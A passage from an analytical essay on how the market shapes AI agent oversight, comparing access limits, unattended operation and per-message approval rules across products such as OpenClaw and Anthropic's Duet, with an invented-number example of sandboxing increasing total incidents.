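The evidence on access fits the first reading. NemoClaw and the university's deployment both restrict what an agent can reach, and OpenClaw's business partners pressed for clearer limits. Some advice to companies also changed from refusing OpenClaw outright to allowing it in a container.

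The evidence on unattended work fits the second. Microsoft sells Scout's agents as always-on, and the industrial companies using NemoClaw want "autonomous" engineers. These customers seem to accept Gwern's argument about speed. They want limits on what the agent can do, but they don't want to supervise it while it works.

The source of approval rules is less clear. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives the example of a user whose brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the receipt in their email and send him the answer, and "The Claw just does it." Anthropic's Duet would have to ask before sending that message. No corporate buyer imposed this rule, since Anthropic sells Duet to individuals. The rule probably comes from Anthropic's own worries about its reputation and liability, or from a judgement that ordinary customers want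 to be asked. Either would still be a kind of market constraint.

Both readings could also be true while the total risk rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer has banned OpenClaw, five employees run it secretly, and each agent has a 10% chance a year of a serious incident. The employer can expect 0.5 incidents a year. It then buys a sandboxed version that reduces the chance to 2%, and fifty employees start using it. Each agent is now five times safer, but the expected number of incidents has doubled to one a year. The employer may gladly accept this if the fifty agents do useful work. But safer versions make companies willing to run more agents, so the number of controlled products doesn't by itself show that the market is reducing risk.

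Much of this evidence is less than a year old and covers a period when even the best agents often failed at everyday tasks. Companies have an obvious reason to keep approvals while agents are that unreliable. The two readings will be easier to tell apart if reliability improves and one supplier drops an approval rule to attract customers who find it tiresome. If Anthropic then kept asking for Duet users' approval before every message, and those users stayed, the first reading would look much stronger.
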